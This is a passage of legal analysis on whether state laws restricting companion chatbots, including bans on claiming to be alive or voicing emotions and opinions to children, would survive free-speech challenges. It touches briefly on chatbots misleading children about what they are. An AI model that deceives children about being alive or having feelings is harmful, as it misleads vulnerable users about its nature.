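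Whether these laws survive a free-speech challenge depends largely on whether courts treat a chatbot's output as someone's speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's case was not prepared to do so at an early stage, but her decision does not bind other courts. The states can argue that they regulate the design of a product, and that a program's claim to be alive is false. That argument is strong for clauses (a) and (g) and for California's rule on claims of emotion. It is weaker for New York's clause on opinions, because "I think the ending is sad" deceives a child only about the program, if at all, and a ban on opinions looks like a ban on a kind of content. Children also have a right to receive speech, including stories about characters with feelings. If a court struck down the opinions clause, the law's other clauses could remain in force because it provides for its parts to stand separately.
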